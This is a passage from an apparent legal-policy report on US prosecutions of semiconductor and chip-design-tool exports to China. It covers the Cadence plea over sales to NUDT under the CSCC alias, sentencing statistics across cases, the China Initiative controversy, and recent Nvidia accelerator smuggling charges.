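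The ruling is especially useful in Entity List cases because the best proof of the customer's identity may be in messages and sales records that a trader keeps in China. American agents cannot easily search an office there, but they may be able to search a laptop that the trader brings through Boston. Barron relied on what agents had learned before Qin landed, so the decision gives less support to a similar search of a trader they know little about.

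### The supercomputer listings of February 2015

On 18 February 2015 BIS added NUDT and three national supercomputing centres, in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, to the Entity List. NUDT, which had received Sun's server in 1997, had since used American processors and circuit boards to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers. US officials believed these machines supported simulations of nuclear explosions, which help scientists study weapons without testing them.

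Tianhe-2 was then the fastest supercomputer in the world and ran on Intel processors. Intel applied for a licence to supply more for an upgrade, but the US government refused.

Instead of buying American processors, NUDT could design its own. It has developed chips for its supercomputers, including Tianhe-2, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales*. But the listing also applied to American design tools, so NUDT's suppliers needed a licence for those too.

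### What chip-design tools do for a supercomputer builder

The microwave amplifiers in Shih's case were small enough for a designer to lay out component by component. A modern processor has billions of transistors, so its designers depend on electronic design automation (EDA), the software and hardware that Cadence sells. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write code that describes what each part of the processor should do.
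2. They simulate the design to look for mistakes.
3. Software converts the code into a network of basic logic circuits.
4. Other software decides where to put each circuit and how to route the wires between them, a stage called physical implementation.
5. The engineers check that signals will arrive on time and that the factory can make the pattern, then send the finished layout to the factory.

Simulating a chip of this size on ordinary computers is very slow, so Cadence also sells machines that can be configured to behave like the unfinished chip. Engineers can run real software on these machines and fix errors that would be very expensive to correct after manufacture. Cadence also licenses ready-made designs for common parts of a chip.

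NUDT's paperwork covered several of these stages. A 2017 bidding document was for physical implementation, and a 2018 agreement was for a "hardware simulation accelerator". The statement of facts that Cadence accepted does not identify any chip that NUDT designed with the tools, so it is unclear how much the tools contributed to any particular supercomputer.

The Department of Justice's *Information*, the charging document against Cadence, divides the exports to NUDT between 2015 and 2020 into four groups.

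| What Cadence supplied | Exports | Classifications included |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware on loan | 22 | 3B991 and EAR99 |
| Software | 17 | 3D991 or EAR99 |
| Hardware sold | 10 | 3B991 |
| Ready-made designs and related technology | 7 | 3E991 |
| **Total** | **56** | |

These classifications carry some of the lightest controls in the EAR. An unlisted civilian chip company in China could generally have bought the same products without a licence. The loans also counted as exports, because the rules apply to goods sent abroad whether or not the customer buys them.

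The products were worth $45.3 million altogether. That figure includes the market value of the loaned hardware and of other tools for which Cadence had recorded no revenue, so the company's sales were lower.

For most of the past decade, the legality of selling design software and technology to China has depended mainly on the buyer. According to Cadence's annual report (*FY 2025 Form 10-K*), BIS told the company on 23 May 2025 that all such exports needed a licence, whoever the buyer was, then withdrew the requirement on 2 July.

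### A customer with two names

Since at least 2002, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had sold to a customer called Central South CAD Center, or CSCC. The customer database gave its address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha. NUDT had a building at 54 Deya Road.

BIS did not list CSCC as an alias of NUDT until June 2022, almost two years after Cadence stopped selling to it. A salesperson who checked only the name CSCC against the Entity List at the time of the exports would have found nothing. Prosecutors therefore had to show that CSCC was an alias for NUDT and that people at Cadence knew this.

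The deliveries, contacts and contracts were strong evidence that the customer was NUDT. The subsidiary's staff installed hardware on NUDT's campus, at addresses that differed from those on CSCC's purchase orders. Technicians knew that the site belonged to the military and had strict rules about installing equipment. The subsidiary sent software keys to NUDT email addresses, and its contacts for the CSCC account were NUDT professors. Some contracts named NUDT as the customer.

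Employees had also discussed the ban in writing. On the day of the listing, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff that sales to NUDT would need licences. In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". In January 2016 a salesperson told an NUDT professor that future projects could continue under the CSCC name or another one, and the professor agreed to keep using CSCC.

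That March a regional sales director explained in a presentation that the Commerce Department had "embargoed" NUDT over its supercomputers. The audience included the salesperson responsible for CSCC and the vice-president for Asia-Pacific sales. The vice-president had recently invited an NUDT manager to a conference. When the email to NUDT bounced, he forwarded the error message, commenting that his "invitation to CSCC is rejected".

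The salesperson also had a strong financial motive, since commissions potentially linked to CSCC made up almost half of their total pay in 2020. The share was below 1.5% for the three more senior managers identified by number in the plea agreement.

Some employees hid the connection from the rest of the company. In October 2019, for example, a sales manager had a colleague recall a weekly email that linked CSCC to the Chinese armed forces and resend it without the reference. But Cadence's systems contained many clues, including the NUDT email addresses, and until 2019 the company had only one export control officer.

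In mid-2020, after BIS tightened its rules on sales to military users in China, compliance staff found no public record that CSCC existed and saw that its contacts and equipment were at NUDT. Cadence ended the relationship around 10 September. Ordinary checks on the customer's address and email accounts could probably have revealed the connection years earlier.

### The transfer to Phytium

In early October 2020, CSCC's head objected to the decision, complaining to a senior Cadence executive that other American companies were still doing business with CSCC. He also wrote that CSCC was "effectively Feiteng", the Chinese name of Phytium, a processor designer. The executive passed the message on to other senior executives.

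Cadence then agreed to let Phytium take over CSCC's contracts. It checked that Phytium was a separate legal entity and obtained non-NUDT addresses for the equipment. Phytium promised in writing that its products would not support military items and that no one connected with a listed organisation would use Cadence's tools.

Phytium was not on the Entity List at the time, so these checks might have been reasonable for a new sale. But the EAR also forbid anyone to transfer or service an item they know was exported illegally. Cadence had learned that the tools sold to CSCC had gone to NUDT, so it could not lawfully transfer them without permission from BIS, even to a suitable new owner.

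There were also good reasons to doubt that Phytium was independent. It had supplied processors for the Tianhe supercomputers, according to public reports available in 2020. Its staff had downloaded software that Cadence had sold to CSCC, and a 2019 testing agreement placed its Changsha branch on NUDT's campus. Phytium paid nothing for the contracts. When Cadence employees prepared an inventory check that December, they listed the same NUDT professor as the contact for both accounts, and one remarked that the two were the same customer.

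Cadence transferred software and chip designs to Phytium between about November 2020 and February 2021. BIS sent Cadence a subpoena that February. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March, before transferring any hardware, and BIS added Phytium to the Entity List eight days later for supporting the Chinese military.

This last stage makes it harder to blame only a few salespeople in China. The parent company's compliance staff had correctly stopped the sales to CSCC, but within three months Cadence had approved an arrangement that left some of the same technology with a close partner of the same university.

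### The criminal and civil charges

In the criminal case, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiring to violate the export rules. The charge covered the exports to NUDT and the transfers to Phytium between February 2015 and April 2021.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) alleged 61 civil violations in its *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*. Fifty-six were for the exports to NUDT and two for the transfers to Phytium, according to BIS's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025). The other three allegations were that gaps in Cadence's systems let the Russian chipmaker Mikron and two Chinese companies, Huawei and SMIC, keep downloading software after BIS had listed them, according to *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, by Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues.

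BIS could fine Cadence for those downloads even if no one had intended to break the law. The criminal charge required wilfulness, and prosecutors also needed a legal basis for holding the company responsible.

BIS relied on its broad definition of knowledge in its case over the exports to NUDT. Hughes Hubbard's *$140M US Export Controls Enforcement Action* explains that Cadence admitted having reason to know that its products were going to the university. The evidence for the criminal charge was stronger, because employees had written about both the ban and the false name.

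### How $213 million became $140.6 million

The criminal penalties came to $117.8 million and the civil penalty to $95.3 million, about $213 million in total. Cadence paid much less than that because each department credited some of the money Cadence owed the other against its own penalties.

| | Criminal case | Civil case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $72.5 million | $95.3 million | $167.8 million |
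| Forfeiture | $45.3 million | None | $45.3 million |
| **Before credits** | **$117.8 million** | **$95.3 million** | **$213.1 million** |
| Credit for the other case | −$24.8 million | −$47.7 million | −$72.5 million |
| **Amount paid** | **$93.0 million** | **$47.7 million** | **$140.6 million** |

The criminal fine started from the legal maximum of twice the gross gain, about $90.6 million. Without the twice-the-gain rule, the maximum for a single count would have been $500,000. Prosecutors and Cadence treated the full $45.3 million value of the products as the gain, without subtracting the cost of providing them. Prosecutors then took 20% off the $90.6 million for Cadence's cooperation and improvements to its export controls.

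After the credits, the criminal and civil fines were $47,656,000 each, for a total equal to the civil penalty BIS had originally imposed. The criminal case therefore added only the $45.3 million forfeiture to what Cadence paid, although it also brought a guilty plea and the prospect of a felony conviction.

Duffy and colleagues thought BIS had imposed the maximum civil penalty. The penalty was slightly more than twice the value of the exports to NUDT, and part of it was probably for the five other violations. In total, Cadence paid about three times the value of what it had exported.

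Cadence's shares rose 6.5% after it announced the settlement, though the main reason may have been its quarterly results, which it published the same day.

### Limited credit for cooperation

Cadence did not report itself, so prosecutors gave it no credit for voluntary disclosure. The company had identified the link between CSCC and NUDT by September 2020, about five months before BIS sent the subpoena. Under the Justice Department's policy at the time, a company that promptly disclosed a violation, cooperated fully and fixed the problem could generally avoid a guilty plea unless there were aggravating factors.

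After the subpoena, Cadence investigated its own conduct, pointed officials to damaging documents, arranged interviews and agreed to extend the time limits for bringing charges. It received only partial credit for cooperating because it did not take the initiative to obtain some employees' messages or arrange interviews with certain staff in China, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

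The records that Cadence gave investigators came from outside China. Chinese law bars companies from giving foreign prosecutors information stored in China without official approval, which may explain some of the gaps. Agents had a chance to examine Qin's devices when he traveled, but they had no similar way to reach sales staff who stayed in China.

In June 2026, the German technology company Bosch had a better outcome than Cadence. It agreed to pay $36 million over exports to Huawei and, after cooperating, avoided prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. The cases are not fully comparable, because Huawei is a commercial company and prosecutors had accused Cadence of supplying a military university under a false name.

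### Whether the parent company was responsible

Duffy and colleagues, lawyers at Fenwick, criticised prosecutors for charging the American parent. Under US law, a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's acts merely because it owns it. Prosecutors have to show that the subsidiary was acting as the parent's agent, which depends on how far the parent controlled it. According to the court papers, Cadence China acted on Cadence's behalf, but the papers included little detail about that control. They also showed that employees in China hid the customer's identity from the parent's compliance staff.

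This is a serious objection to how prosecutors described the 56 exports. It is less persuasive for the Phytium transfers, because Cadence itself approved them after learning about NUDT, and its senior executives had received the message equating CSCC with Phytium. But the 56 exports accounted for the $45.3 million on which prosecutors based the fine and forfeiture.

No court has tested the argument, because Cadence gave up its right to contest the facts when it agreed to plead guilty. Charging only the subsidiary would have been less effective in practice. Chitron's parent company in Shenzhen had refused to appear for trial, and Duffy and colleagues suggested that Chinese law could make it unworkable for a Chinese company to admit such a crime in an American court.

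### No reported charges against individuals

In mid-2025, Duffy and colleagues found no public record of charges against the employees involved, and none appears to have emerged since. Cadence dismissed a sales manager in February 2021 and the salesperson responsible for CSCC in September 2024. The regional sales director left in September 2021. All three lived in China, beyond the reach of American courts unless they travelled.

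The plea agreement does not protect any individual from prosecution, and it requires Cadence to help with investigations of its current and former staff. Prosecutors could still charge individuals within the statute of limitations. Qin went to prison over goods worth a small fraction of Cadence's exports. The difference in outcome reflects where the people lived at least as much as how serious the conduct was.

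### Probation and the missing sentence

Cadence agreed to three years' probation, beginning on the day of sentencing. It must report to prosecutors each year on its export controls during probation, but it does not have to accept an independent monitor. Prosecutors can extend the period by up to a year if Cadence breaks the agreement. Under the civil settlement, Cadence must also complete two audits and send the results to BIS, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025).

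A judge still had to approve the criminal agreement. Prosecutors and Cadence had agreed on a specific sentence, and either could withdraw if the judge rejected it. The Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), updated that September, mentioned no sentence. Cadence's annual report described the agreement and its three-year term of probation but gave no sentencing date.

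Cadence paid the full $140.6 million between July and September 2025. The agreement required it to pay the criminal penalties within ten business days of signing, so the payment does not show that the judge had approved the agreement. No public announcement of a sentence appears to have followed.

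## Penalties, delays and gaps across the cases

Most people imprisoned for illegally exporting chips and similar goods to China received between one and four years, and most companies paid a fine. The table below covers China cases that ended between 2003 and 2025. It includes the cases already described, several smaller ones from the Bureau of Industry and Security's September 2008 list of major cases, and two from the Justice Department's *Summary of Major U.S. Export Enforcement, Economic Espionage* (2013). A dash means that officials did not announce the detail or there was no such penalty.

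| Case | Goods and value | Last export or attempt | Final outcome | Plea or trial | Prison (months) | Fine or forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Microsystems and reseller | Server | 1997 | 2003 | Settlement | Companies only | $77,000 for this export |
| Lattice | Programmable chips, data | 2001 | 2004 | Settlement | Company only | $560,000 |
| Ting-Ih Hsu, Hai Lin Nee | Amplifier chips | – | 2004 | – | None | – |
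| Zheng Zheng, Univision | Low-noise amplifiers | – | 2005 | – | None | $1,000 each |
| Charlie Kuan, Suntek | Video amplifiers | – | 2005 | – | 12 | $339,000 criminal, $462,000 civil |
| Ning Wen, Hailin Lin, Jian Guo Qu | Components, over $500,000 | – | 2006 | Wen: trial | Wen 60, Lin 42, Qu 22 | $50,000 each for Wen and Lin |
| Manten's four owners | Microwave chips and others, over $300,000 | 2004 | 2006 | Pleas | 44, 30, 18, none | $391,337 |
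| Norsal and its president | Microwave amplifiers | 2003 | 2007 | Settlement of civil case | None | $57,000 criminal, $924,000 civil (mostly suspended) |
| WaveLab | Power amplifiers | 2006 | 2008 | Plea | Company only | $100,000 |
| William Tsu | Over 400 circuits | – | 2009 | Plea | 40 | – |
| Hong Wei Xian, Li Li | Hardened memory chips | 2010 | 2011 | Pleas | 24 each | – |
| Lian Yang | Hardened chips, $620,000 | 2010 | 2011 | Plea | 18 | – |
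| Fu-Tain Lu | One microwave amplifier | 2004 | 2012 | Plea | 15 | 36 amplifiers |
| Chitron, Zhen Zhou Wu, Yufeng Wei | Converters and others | 2007 | 2013 | Trial | Wu 84, Wei 23 | Company $15.5 million, Wu $80,882 |
| Timothy Gormley | Over 57 microwave amplifiers (some to India) | 2011 | 2013 | Plea | 42 | $1,000 |
| Philip He | Hardened memory chips, $549,654 | 2011 | 2013 | Plea | 36 | – |
| Jiang Yan, Xianfeng Zuo, Daofu Zhang | Hardened FPGAs | 2015 | 2016 | Pleas | 12, 15, 15 | $63,000 |
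| Peter Zuccarelli | Hardened chips, $1,575,983 | 2016 | 2018 | Plea | 46 | $50,000 |
| Tao Li | Hardened amplifiers and others | 2018 | 2019 | Plea | 40 | – |
| Dynatex | Wafer-cutting machine and supplies, $234,530 | – | 2021 | Settlement | Company only | $469,060 (mostly suspended) |
| Yi-Chi Shih, Kiet Mai | Custom microwave chips | 2014 | 2024 | Shih: trial, Mai: plea | Shih 85, Mai none | Shih $300,000, Mai $5,000 |
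| Cadence | Design tools, $45.3 million | 2021 | 2025 | Agreed plea, settlement | Company only | $140.6 million |

The table leaves out Shuren Qin, who exported hydrophones, and Haoyang Yu, whom a jury convicted only of possessing a trade secret.

### The usual prison term

The 22 final prison terms, from shortest to longest, were 12, 12, 15, 15, 15, 18, 18, 22, 23, 24, 24, 30, 36, 40, 40, 42, 42, 44, 46, 60, 84 and 85 months. The middle two are 24 and 30, so the median is 27 months.

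With so few people, the median changes with small choices about what to count. Adding Qin and Yu lowers it to 24 months. Counting the seven months that Xian and Li Li had already spent in custody raises it to 31. It falls to 23 if the five individual defendants who received probation or only a fine count as zero.

| How the case ended | People imprisoned | Shortest | Median | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
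| Guilty plea | 15 | 12 months | 24 months | 46 months |
| Trial | 4 | 23 months | 72 months | 85 months |
| Not announced | 3 | 12 months | 22 months | 42 months |

The median sentence after a trial was three times the median after a plea, but going to trial probably explains only part of the difference. A prompt guilty plea normally lowers the bottom of a first offender's guideline range by only about a quarter. The defendants who went to trial also included some of the most serious offenders. Wu had run a large export business for a decade, and the jury convicted Shih of fraud and tax crimes as well. Wei also went to trial, but received a shorter term than Xu Weibo, who pleaded guilty in the Manten case.

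Four of the 22 terms changed after the first sentencing. Wu's, Wei's and Qu's fell, and Shih's rose. With the original terms, the median would be 36 months. Anyone who relies on press releases from the day of sentencing will therefore tend to overstate how long these defendants had to serve.

### The delay between export and outcome

In 11 of the cases against individuals, the median delay between the last export or attempted export and the final outcome was about two years, based on the difference between calendar years. The delay was about one year in four cases, two years in four, and six, eight and ten years in the other three.

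No genuine chips left the country in the four cases that took one year. Undercover agents or informants had the evidence before any arrest, and the defendants then pleaded guilty. Shih's case took longest because of his two appeals.

Fu-Tain Lu's case took eight years even though he pleaded guilty. Lu, who owned the Californian exporter Fushine, had asked the manufacturer of a microwave amplifier whether the part needed an export licence. The manufacturer replied that it was controlled for export to China. Fushine shipped it there anyway on 2 April 2004. A grand jury indicted Lu on 1 April 2009, just before the five-year time limit ran out. The Justice Department quoted an email in which the Chinese buyer had asked Fushine not to tell the manufacturer that the user was in China.

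Five company cases have usable dates, with delays of 2, 3, 4, 4 and 6 years and a median of four. Civil cases can be slow even though they require less proof than criminal ones, because officials have less reason to hurry when no one is in custody and companies sometimes agree to extend the time limit, as Cadence did.

These figures understate how long some exports went unpunished, because they start from the last shipment. Cadence's first illegal export to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) was in 2015, a decade before the settlement.

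### Why Shih faced 219 years and received seven

After the jury convicted Shih in 2019, the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA professor faces 219 years in prison* reported the maximum sentence the Justice Department had announced. His final sentence was 85 months, about 3% of that maximum.

Officials reach a figure like 219 years by adding up the maximum sentence for every count, which assumes the judge would impose every maximum and have them served consecutively. Most of Shih's total came from his six mail and wire fraud counts, which added 120 years at up to 20 years each. The two export counts added at most 40.

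Judges rarely sentence this way. Under the sentencing guidelines, they group related counts and calculate one range for the whole case. Shih's first range was 46 to 57 months, according to the Ninth Circuit opinion published by FindLaw. Unlike the maximum, the guideline range also depends on the defendant's criminal record.

The announced maximum sentence does not reliably predict even which defendant will receive the longer sentence. Kiet Mai faced up to ten years for smuggling, twice Zuccarelli's maximum, and got probation. A large total maximum mostly reflects the number of counts prosecutors brought.

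### How the terms compare with national figures

From fiscal year 2008 to 2012, sentences averaged 22 months under the guideline that covers most breaches of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), according to the US Sentencing Commission's *Quick Facts National Defense*. Sentences for exporting arms and military equipment without a licence, which falls under a separate guideline, averaged 36 months.

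The average sentence for export control offenses was 18 months in 2018, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *National Defense Offenders*, and stayed between 16 and 20 months through 2024. It rose to 23 months in 2025, according to the commission's *National Defense Offenses*.

The table's prison terms average 34 months, or 28 if the five people who avoided prison count as zero. Both figures are above the national average in each of these years. One reason may be that the government announces its more serious cases. The national category is also broader, since it covers exports to every country and some financial dealings with states that support terrorism. Several people in the table had exported munitions, for which the average sentence is longer.

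Very few people are sentenced under the export-controls guideline. The Commission's percentages imply about 36 people in the five years to 2012, or seven a year. There were 17 in 2022, 14 in both 2023 and 2024, and 18 in 2025. With numbers this small, two or three long sentences can move the average, so its increase in 2025 may not reflect a harsher policy.

In fiscal year 2024, about two-thirds of people sentenced for national defence offences received less than the guideline range, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. When judges used their general discretion to go lower, they cut the sentence by an average of 55%. These figures also cover terrorism and gun-smuggling cases, but the chip cases fit the same pattern. Of the 15 people in the table who pleaded guilty and went to prison, only Zuccarelli received as much as 46 months, the usual guideline minimum after a plea at base offence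 level 26.

This section is not a proper study of export sentencing, which would need each defendant's guideline calculation. The main academic studies of China-related prosecutions cover economic espionage, a different crime.

### Individuals and companies

No one from Sun, Lattice or Cadence went to prison over the exports in the table. Those who did were mostly owners of small trading companies, engineers with side businesses, and buyers who travelled from China.

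Timothy Gormley was an exception. He was the export control manager at Amplifier Research, an established Pennsylvania manufacturer, and was responsible for getting its export licences. Between 2007 and 2011 he failed to obtain them for more than 57 amplifiers, some of which went to China and India. He was sentenced to 42 months in prison, a longer term than Philip He received, who had hidden chips in baby formula containers.

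The value of the goods explains little of the difference. Lu went to prison for 15 months over one amplifier, while Cadence exported $45.3 million worth of goods. But Lu was in California, and the Cadence employees who dealt with NUDT were in China.

Announced fines can be larger than the amounts paid. Norsal, a New York exporter, and its president, Norman Spector, each agreed in 2007 to a civil fine of $462,000 over microwave amplifiers for China. BIS suspended all of Norsal's fine and asked Spector for only $22,000. It also banned both from exporting for 25 years, which was probably the more serious penalty.

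### Company fines before and after 2007

In fiscal year 2007, BIS imposed just over $5 million in civil penalties across 65 cases, or roughly $80,000 a case. These figures cover exports to all countries. The fiscal year ended two weeks before Congress raised the maximum civil penalty in October 2007.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later fined Seagate $300 million, nearly 60 times the total for fiscal year 2007, for shipping millions of hard disk drives to the Chinese company Huawei. BIS described the fine as its largest standalone administrative penalty. The $252 million penalty against Applied Materials ranks second, according to the *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* (2026).

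The new limit made such fines possible. BIS alleged 61 civil violations by Cadence. Under the $11,000 limit that applied to most of Sun's charges, it could have fined Cadence at most $671,000, but the civil penalty was $95.3 million before credits. Dynatex settled a single charge for $469,060, about 43 times the old limit.

But the law explains only part of the increase in penalties. BIS also pursued larger companies over larger sales, and a penalty tied to the value of the goods grows with the sale. A small exporter may pay no more than before. Dynatex's fine, for example, was smaller than the one Lattice paid in 2004, and BIS suspended most of it.

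Criminal fines show no clear trend, partly because a single case can dominate the figures. BIS investigations led to 16 convictions and $25 million in criminal fines in fiscal year 2007. Chiquita, the banana company, was fined $25 million that September for paying a Colombian paramilitary group, so the other convictions could have added very little.

### Cases missing from the record

The table omits undetected exports, and no one can reliably estimate how many there were. The detected cases are also unlikely to be typical, since many began when a supplier became suspicious.

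Dropped investigations are nearly as hard to find, because agencies seldom announce that they have closed a case without charges. In 2013 the government had more than 350 active investigations of military technology smuggling linked to China, but only about seven people a year had been sentenced under the export-controls guideline. The figures aren't directly comparable, since some smugglers are sentenced under other guidelines and investigations take years. Still, the gap suggests that many investigations end without a conviction.

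Most public information about these cases comes from the agencies that brought them. The Justice Department warned that its 2013 summary was "not exhaustive" and covered only select cases. The 2019 edition, *Summary of Major U.S. Export Enforcement, Economic Espionage, and Sanctions-Related Criminal Cases*, likewise described "some of the major" prosecutions. These summaries help readers find convictions, but they cannot show how often prosecutors win or what an average case looks like.

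The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a compilation of cases as a warning to exporters. The July 2024 edition (BIS, 2024) lists Shih and the three men who tried to buy Xilinx chips among its China cases. It lists Zuccarelli under Russia, though he also supplied China's space programme, so counting only the China chapter misses the largest of the satellite-chip cases. That chapter omits Haoyang Yu, whom a jury acquitted of the export charges, but it also omits Shuren Qin, who pleaded guilty, so Yu's absence does not prove that BIS leaves out its failures.

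The government's account of the harm is also hard to check. Officials usually describe what a chip could do in a radar or missile, and when a defendant pleads guilty, no defence expert challenges that description in court. The Chitron trial was unusual because it revealed a disagreement between two government departments.

### Defendants who stayed abroad

Prison statistics leave out people whom US authorities have charged but cannot arrest. In the cases described earlier, these include the two men who tried to buy Lattice's chips and Han Li, whom prosecutors accused of arranging the sale of the wafer-cutting machine. Counting those three as prison terms of zero, alongside the table's 27 individual defendants, lowers the median from 23 months to 20. The true effect is probably larger, because courts often keep an indictment sealed while the suspect is abroad.

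Fugitives tend to be those closest to the final customer. A trader who buys the chips in New Jersey or Texas risks arrest, while the person in Beijing or Shenzhen who placed the order does not. In Lu's case, prosecutors also charged the Chinese buyer, Everjet, but the Justice Department's summary gave an outcome only for Lu. The people in prison may therefore have been easier to replace than those who organised the purchases.

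Some defendants in cases involving Russia and India also remained overseas. In 2012, prosecutors charged 11 people with supplying chips to the Russian military. Agents arrested eight in Houston, but the other three remained free abroad. Two men accused of helping to send components to Indian missile and rocket organisations also stayed abroad, while their two co-defendants were sentenced in Washington.

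Companies based in China can also fail to appear in US court, as Chitron's parent did. In December 2012 the state-owned builder China Nuclear Industry Huaxing Construction pleaded guilty to illegally sending American coatings to a nuclear reactor in Pakistan. According to the Justice Department, it was the first company from mainland China to plead guilty in a US export case. The court fined Huaxing $2 million, half of which it would not have to pay if it completed five years' probation.

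If prosecutors file an indictment in time, they can usually wait years for the defendant to travel. Until an arrest, the charge mainly restricts where the defendant can safely go. Lin Chen was arrested in Chicago in 2024, more than eight years after the sale of the wafer-cutting machine.

### The dispute over the China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department announced the China Initiative, a programme to coordinate its work against Chinese espionage and technology theft. Civil rights groups objected that it encouraged suspicion of people of Chinese descent. Academics objected to fraud cases over researchers' disclosures in grant applications, saying these cases were frightening scientists.

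Critics could point to evidence from before the Initiative. Andrew Kim's *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* examined a random sample of 136 cases under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015, involving 187 defendants. Kim inferred each defendant's ethnicity from their name and concluded that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as others. Innocence is hard to infer from court records because prosecutors may drop a case for reasons other than innocence. Kim also acknowledged that some causes of the disparities could be benign.

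*Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a research summary from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports a similar pattern. Defendants with Chinese names faced harsher indictments but were 13.2% more likely to be acquitted or have their cases dismissed. Those convicted received harsher punishments on average. Being a US citizen gave Chinese Americans no significant advantage in prosecutors' decisions. The higher rate of failed cases suggests that prosecutors applied a lower standard of evidence to defendants with Chinese names, though differences in the types of case could also contribute.

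The department ended the Initiative on 23 February 2022, after a review by Matthew Olsen, its head of national security. Olsen (2022), in *Countering Nation-State Threats*, said the prosecutions came from "genuine national security concerns". But he accepted that grouping them under one name had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department used a lower standard for cases connected with China. He said the department was targeting the Chinese government and its agents, and that no one should be treated differently because of their ethnicity or family ties.

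Olsen promised closer supervision of cases against academics. Prosecutors would consider the evidence of intent, the connection to national security, and whether a civil penalty would be enough. He made no similar concession about export cases, which he said the department would continue to pursue aggressively.

The criticism applies less directly to most of the chip cases. Both studies concern economic espionage, and nearly all the criminal cases in the table ended before the Initiative began in November 2018. The cases against Shih, Mai and Tao Li ended later, but Shih and Mai were indicted and Tao Li was arrested before it began. The evidence was also often stronger than in a dispute over a grant form, because defendants had signed false statements about the customer or told undercover agents how they planned to avoid the licence rules.

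Haoyang Yu's case fits the criticism better because the judge found evidence of implicit bias, although Yu's discrimination claim failed. The jury acquitted him of both export charges three months after the Initiative ended.

Nothing in the table suggests that people without Chinese connections received lighter sentences. Gormley and Zuccarelli, whom officials did not link to China by birth or family, received two of the longest sentences among defendants who pleaded guilty. But two people are too few for a comparison, and a list of convictions cannot show whether agents ignored similar conduct by others. Testing that would require files on exporters whom the government decided not to investigate.

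## What the record suggests for policing controls on AI accelerators

In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia processors to China. Introl, a data-centre contractor, called this the first conviction in a case about diverting AI chips. The plea came three years after the controls began. Most prosecutions since then are unfinished, so the older cases remain the best available guide to how they will end. But AI accelerators are a different kind of product from the chips in those cases, and the sums are far larger.

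### Ordinary products in very large quantities

Radiation-hardened chips have so few buyers that a stranger's order for 312 of them made the manufacturer suspicious. But AI accelerators are commercial goods that data-centre companies buy by the thousand, usually inside servers assembled by another company. Distributors and resellers handle many of the sales, so Nvidia may never deal with the person who sends its chips abroad. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reported that Hsu bought his chips from a supplier in North Carolina.

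Older models also keep their value. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, yet prosecutors allege that a group in Florida was still sending it to China in January 2025.

The most valuable goods in the older cases were the design tools, worth $45.3 million, that Cadence sent to the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) over about five years. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, over a scheme in which a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, allegedly at the men's direction. Prosecutors gave no total for what reached China, but they allege that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Those few weeks of shipments would be worth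 11 times as much as Cadence's exports to NUDT.

Smuggling hundreds of servers is harder to hide than smuggling 200 chips, which Philip He packed into baby formula containers by himself. The servers require a warehouse, a freight company and people to repack them, and anyone involved may later give evidence.

### Proving that a processor needed a licence

Classification should cause prosecutors less trouble than it did in *Wu* or *Shih*. The main criterion in ECCN 3A090 is a performance score calculated from the chip's design. A jury does not have to decide what the designer intended the chip for, and it should not matter whether anyone had tested the chip before export.

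The date of the export still matters, because BIS keeps changing the limits. In October 2023 it removed the condition about how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, after Nvidia had designed chips for China with slower connections. A seller could lawfully ship one of those chips to an ordinary Chinese company before the change took effect, but needed a licence afterwards. Performance limits also become outdated, as the Sun Microsystems case showed.

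Proving where the chips were going is harder. Most of the alleged routes ran through Malaysia, Thailand or Singapore, and an exporter could generally send AI accelerators to those countries without a licence. The paperwork could therefore look correct when the goods left the United States. Prosecutors have to show that the exporter knew the chips would continue to China, which was also the main factual issue in the cases involving shipments through Hong Kong.

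Sellers now collect some of the evidence. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, of Atlanta, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in the name of a Thai company. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not for China. Prosecutors allege this was false, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. If they are right, the signed certification will serve as evidence against him, as the end-user form for Manten's amplifiers did against Xu Weibo.

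### The main cases up to December 2026

In an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper, Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 processors. Prosecutors also charged Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia technology company, and Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York one, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The goods allegedly passed through a US warehouse where workers replaced Nvidia's markings with a made-up brand's label.

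In Florida, prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 in a case involving Janford Realtor, a company that had never handled a property deal. The group allegedly sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Agents stopped two further shipments, one of 50 H200s and one of ten supercomputers containing H100s. The payments from China totaled more than $3.89 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* (Axelbank, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that a Tampa man had admitted export violations in the scheme.

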